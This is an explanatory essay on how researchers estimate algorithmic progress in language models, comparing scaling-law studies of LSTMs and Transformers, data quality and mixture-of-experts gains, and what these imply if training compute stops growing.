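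Whitfill illustrated the size of the bias with simulations that used the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set true progress at 45 percent a year and β at 0.37, then ran 1,000 simulations at each of several correlations between ln(D) and ε. The regression estimated progress at 16.5 percent a year when the correlation was 0.5, and at 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much algorithms differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

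There is some evidence for a negative correlation. Controlled experiments give a data exponent, β, of about 0.37, while the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives 0.040 (0.030 after revisions). The estimated rate of algorithmic progress, r, is β_year divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make progress look about nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

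Ho and colleagues had already suggested that the range of model scales could explain the difference. About 80 percent of the models they studied with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws have similar slopes over much of this range and diverge clearly only outside it, so it is hard to tell their exponents apart using these data.

The two exponents also apply to different quantities. The exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss caused by limited data. For a model with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* give 0.46 for this part and 2.73 for the total loss, so the total loss falls with data at a slope of only about 0.06. Ho and colleagues' formula has no minimum loss, and its data term makes up roughly half the total, so its exponent of 0.04 corresponds to a slope of about 0.02. By this comparison,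 the experimental slope is about three times as steep, although the experimental exponent is about nine times as large.

Whitfill's formulas also limit how much of the gap selection can explain. The two simulated results imply that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, so g is about 0.95. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper estimates r as 0.036/0.040 = 0.9, so g + r is about 1.85. If selection alone had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, the true sum would be only 0.20. That is less than the growth in data alone, so algorithms would have had to get worse every year, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

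A much smaller selection bias would still be enough to undermine the estimate. In this simplified formula, if selection had cut β roughly in half, true progress in using data would be zero. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the criticized paper's first author, Anson Ho, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thought that progress of several times a year was likely, because different methods had pointed to similar rates.

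### What better data could fix

| Source of the difference | Effect on the cross-paper slope | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different error measures | Either direction | Test every model on the same measure |
| No floor | Flatter | Fit a floor to a wide range of models |
| Fixed datasets | Flatter | Record model size and data separately |
| Different ways to count compute | Either direction | Use one formula for all models |
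| Better algorithms over time | Steeper | Include the date or model family |
| Noisy compute estimates | Flatter | Publish exact operation counts |
| Selective publication | Usually flatter | Publish ordinary small models too |
| Compute matched to algorithms | Either direction | Vary compute independently of algorithm quality |

Most of these remedies require only better records. The last is harder, because papers rarely report why a developer chose its budget. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Researchers could also look for an outside event that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. A delay in chip deliveries might qualify, if it affected strong and weak developers alike.

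Even with perfect records, the two designs would estimate different quantities, because a simple regression across papers includes the gains from improved recipes and a controlled experiment does not. If compute and algorithms both advance steadily, the two slopes are related by

field's slope = fixed-recipe slope + yearly gain from algorithms × years per tenfold increase in compute

In the hypothetical example, a field that increases its compute tenfold every year has a slope of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. If it takes four years for each tenfold increase, the slope is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. Halving the error therefore seems to take about 200 times the compute in the fast-growing field and 23 times in the slow one, even though the effect of compute and the pace of invention are the same in both. A cross-paper slope thus depends partly on how quickly compute grew.

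Including the year brings the regression closer to the fixed-recipe slope. But Thompson and colleagues pointed out that finding better algorithms may itself require more computing power. If so, some of the gain attributed to the year comes from compute used in research. A government deciding how much computing power to fund for research would need to count that gain, although a developer deciding whether to enlarge an existing model could ignore it.

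Published results rarely show how well older training techniques would perform with more compute. For example, Epoch AI points out that they don't show how well a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have performed using only the techniques available at the time.

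## Retraining old architectures to test the gap

Developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers before compute budgets grew large. Researchers can estimate how LSTMs would have scaled by training both architectures again on the same data at several sizes. The results show whether the Transformer shifts the curve of performance against compute sideways or makes it steeper.

The answer affects how to read the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated from published language models, since their formula assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Suppose the old design has exponent b₀, the new one has exponent b₁, and both have the same floor. A model of the new design trained with compute C then matches one of the old design trained with g · C, where

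g = constant · C^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

If b₁ is 20 percent larger than b₀, each tenfold increase in C multiplies g by about 1.6.

### Evidence from translation, speech and text

Hestness and colleagues claimed in 2017 that better models shift the curve without changing its slope. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came to much the same conclusion for machine translation. A standard translation Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The team compared it with a hybrid whose decoder was an LSTM and with a decoder-only Transformer like the GPT models. Each had about 300 million parameters, and the training sets contained up to 512 million sentence pairs. The team fitted the losses with

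L = a · (1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited capacity of the model. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three designs well. The constant a was only 2 percent higher for the hybrid than for the standard Transformer, a handicap that about 8 percent more data would offset.

This is weak evidence about compute, because the experiment varied the data and kept the model size fixed. The hybrid also had a higher K. With unlimited data, the fitted law gives it a loss of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the standard Transformer. A developer would eventually have to enlarge the hybrid to keep up, and the experiment doesn't show how much compute that would take. The hybrid kept a Transformer encoder, and Bansal and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for very different designs.

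Kaplan and colleagues compared full LSTMs with Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones. This comparison doesn't give a compute exponent either, but it suggests one reason the designs could scale differently, since a model that makes better use of earlier text has more to learn from.

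*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) directly compares the compute exponents of LSTMs and Transformers on speech. Droppo and Elibol trained both to predict the next moments of a recording, using 23,000 hours of voice commands from people's homes. The two loss curves had the same floor but different exponents, 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute raises its gain over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.5. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected Transformers to overtake them as models grew.

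Slopes also differ among newer designs. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, most of them variants of the Transformer. The standard Transformer had the best slope, although it was not the best design at every size. One alternative, LConv, replaces the Transformer's comparison of all tokens with a filter that covers only nearby ones. The two designs were nearly equal at the smallest size, where LConv had a loss of 2.50 and a standard Transformer that used almost the same compute had a loss of 2.47. At the largest size, LConv's loss was 1.75 and the Transformer's was 1.49, even though LConv used about 20 percent more compute.

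Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, with settings that closely followed an earlier project built on standard Transformers. Better tuning might have helped some of the other architectures. They also didn't include an LSTM, so their results don't measure the effect of switching from LSTMs to Transformers, the change that mattered most for the published record of language models.

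### Small improvements overlap

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the changes that contributed to it. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time, using a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters as the baseline. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

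| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal after each processing step | Rescaling it before each step | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simple rule for updating weights | AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| Fixed wave patterns to mark word positions | Rotary encoding, which marks relative positions | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
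| LayerNorm, a way to rescale the signal | RMSNorm, a simpler way | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

They then reversed several of these changes at once to build a "Retro" Transformer, similar to the 2017 original but still trained with AdamW. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55x for the modern version over the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33x. Multiplication also overestimated the modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM, which was 21.7x predicted and 7.9x measured.

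They suggest that an old component does more harm in a modern model than in its original model, where the other parts suited it. If so, testing components one at a time would exaggerate how much each contributed to progress. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain because the measured gains come from fitted scaling laws, and individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

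Some changes were too hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues used other studies' estimates of about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have more parameters without using more compute per token. Including these estimates brings the total to about 76x, which is still roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

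### The gap between LSTMs and Transformers

To see whether larger models gain more, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text from C4. In every fit, the team subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss.

| Design | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | About 31,000 times |
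| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | About 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | About 1,700 times |

The two Transformers' curves have nearly the same slope, so design changes since 2017 mostly shifted the curve. Replacing SGD with AdamW also made little difference to the slope. But the LSTM's curve is much flatter. The modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor), and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor).

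Even the figure of 29 probably includes some extrapolation. By the fitted law, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or only roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP by the C ≈ 6ND rule.

### Extrapolating to 3,360-fold

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate of a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

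| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The change of rule refers to how developers split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed on this split because of differences in counting and tuning. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's loss formula as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's split. They did not train models to test the change. The calculated waste is close to zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP and grows at larger budgets. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which the team admits is unclear for many models. It also combines two scaling laws with different compute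 exponents, 0.154 in Hoffmann's formula and about 0.09 for the team's own Transformers.

Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the log gain. This share has been fairly stable across versions of the study, but the total has changed. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930 and a share close to 90 percent. An earlier summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that ran the study, gave a share of 91 percent at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

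Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, and conclude that a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. They treat both figures as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues' figure covers only 2014 to 2023. At Ho and colleagues' rate of one halving of the compute needed every 7.5 months, the full eleven years would give a gain of about 200,000, leaving a factor of about 60 unexplained. The experiments may therefore explain less of the published trend than Gundlach and colleagues conclude, although they still show how a few changes could produce a gain in the thousands.

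### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by about five powers of ten, and small errors in the slopes can change it greatly. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the fitted coefficients fixed instead, which also changed the losses in the tested range, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case.

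The statistical intervals are much narrower, at most 0.001 on either side of each exponent, but they don't account for mistakes in tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, in short runs that used 5 percent of the full amount of text, and kept most other settings fixed. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledged that a more thorough search might narrow the gap or change the slope. A recent study, for example, found settings that let SGD train Transformers nearly as well as Adam, though researchers had long thought SGD was much worse.

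The LSTM design becomes less realistic as the curve is extended. All the LSTMs in the main comparison had one layer, which was sensible at these sizes because two-layer LSTMs did worse in the team's tests and had an even flatter slope. At 10²² FLOP, however, the extrapolated curve describes a very wide LSTM with one layer, while a developer with that much compute would probably use many. The best LSTMs in Droppo and Elibol's preliminary tests had about one layer for every 256 units of width.

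The short text lengths used in training could bias the result in either direction. The team trained every model on 128-token passages, which gives Transformers little chance to use the advantage on later tokens that Kaplan and colleagues found. But the LSTMs' training method corrected errors across only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for them to learn longer patterns.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted the basic argument about scale but described the method as "heroically extrapolating." He noted that how strongly the results depend on scale might itself change with scale. He also warned against relying too much on a single study and wanted to see the experiment repeated with larger models.

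The evidence that Transformers have a steeper curve is good within the tested range, especially since Droppo and Elibol found the same pattern in speech. The figure of 3,360 is much less certain. It shows that a modest difference in slope could explain much of the published trend, but it isn't a measurement of how an LSTM would perform at the scale of a 2023 model.

### Progress depends on the point of comparison

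When scaling slopes differ, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. No new algorithm is introduced during the series. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs still grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, which implies no progress.

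Progress relative to an old method could therefore stay fast for years as budgets grow, even if developers find nothing better than the methods they already use.

The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute is fixed. The constants in the fitted laws imply that a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 1,400 times as much. But if the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a Retro Transformer matches it with about 1/230 of the compute. The gain is smaller because the models are compared at a higher loss, where the two curves are closer together. The study's total of 3,360 is close to what the constants give when the Transformer has the 2023 budget. If the LSTM had that budget instead, the total would be nearer 600.

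### Other methods that improve with scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already distinguished "compute-independent" advances, which help about equally at all scales, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times, using the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The smaller Transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat an older system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23 times.

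They also tested several smaller changes on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
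| Multi-query attention, which shares some calculations | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The changes that Sanderson and colleagues expected to depend on compute did help more in the larger model, but the supposedly independent ones became much less useful. The gain from combining the independent changes fell by almost half in a model only about twice as big, which doesn't fit the idea of a constant gain. However, the two sizes are too close together to establish a trend, and some results for the larger model seem inconsistent. For example, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), yet its reported gain is below 1.

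Sanderson and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to benefit from scale too, but they did not train any. They based their estimate of a 7- to 11-fold gain on other teams' results. The upper figure comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with those used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but the two training runs also differed in hardware, data and many other ways.

Data from Tay and colleagues, who tested a mixture-of-experts design called the Switch Transformer, give a rough indication that this gain grows. Interpolating between their standard Transformers gives an estimate of the compute a standard Transformer would need to match each Switch model's loss. It would need about 1.2 times as much compute as the smallest Switch model, and about 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 times as much as the next three sizes. The largest Switch model did worse than a standard Transformer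 that used less compute, but Tay and colleagues had warned that they scaled it badly.

Later studies found larger gains. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes two of them. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain increases with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2. Replacing it with 7 would raise their total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 12,000, and the scale-dependent share of the log gain from 88 to about 97 percent.

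### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so their experiments couldn't detect any progress that came from better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data produced most of the recent gains. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but perform far better. Millidge's explanation is that Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to those on benchmarks. He conceded that he had no detailed evidence and suggested testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

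Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer throughout. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they measured the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

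At the largest budget, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. However, they put the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues also showed a combined gain much smaller than the product. Data still had the larger effect in either order. The newer data multiplies the gain by about 4 when added to the newer recipe, while the newer recipe multiplies it by only about 1.2 when added to the newer data.

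This result conflicts less with the LSTM results than it seems to. The experiment starts with GPT-2, a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural change, the switch from LSTMs. Both studies found fairly small gains from changes to the recipe since GPT-2. The 22,000-fold estimate also concerns loss on fixed texts, while Patel and Han used benchmark scores, which training data can target more directly.

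It is also unclear whether the data gain would hold at larger scales. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and so benefit more from careful selection, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that in translation, filtering lowered the loss on small datasets, but with enough data, a model of fixed size reached the same loss with or without it. The benchmarks also favored some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

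Ho thinks that both data and scale-dependent methods matter. In his essay, he points out that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than a method that needs scale. But he notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### If training compute stops growing

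These explanations lead to different forecasts if training runs stopped getting larger, for example because of chip shortages or a legal limit. Efficiency would keep improving at about the old rate if most of the measured progress came from a steady supply of methods that work at any scale, but it would improve more slowly if most of the progress came from using a few methods at ever larger scales.

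Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to estimate the difference. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew along its historical path, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions gave a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months. The fitted constants in the latest version imply gains of roughly 9,000-fold and 160-fold, but the doubling times barely change.

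If pretraining compute were frozen, efficiency would probably double more slowly than every 13 months, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can't happen again. In the latest version, the later changes that don't depend on scale multiply efficiency by only 2.6, which over the same eight years is one doubling in almost six years. But this figure leaves out gains from better data. Patel and Han's combined gain of 1.57 times a year, which includes data and is measured at a fixed budget, corresponds to a doubling about every 18 months.

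Forethought also warns that the past may be a poor guide to what would happen if compute were frozen at a much higher level. Methods that were useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP could become worthwhile at 10²⁷ FLOP or more, and researchers would have had little time to look for them. Progress after a freeze could then be faster than expected from the small-scale experiments.
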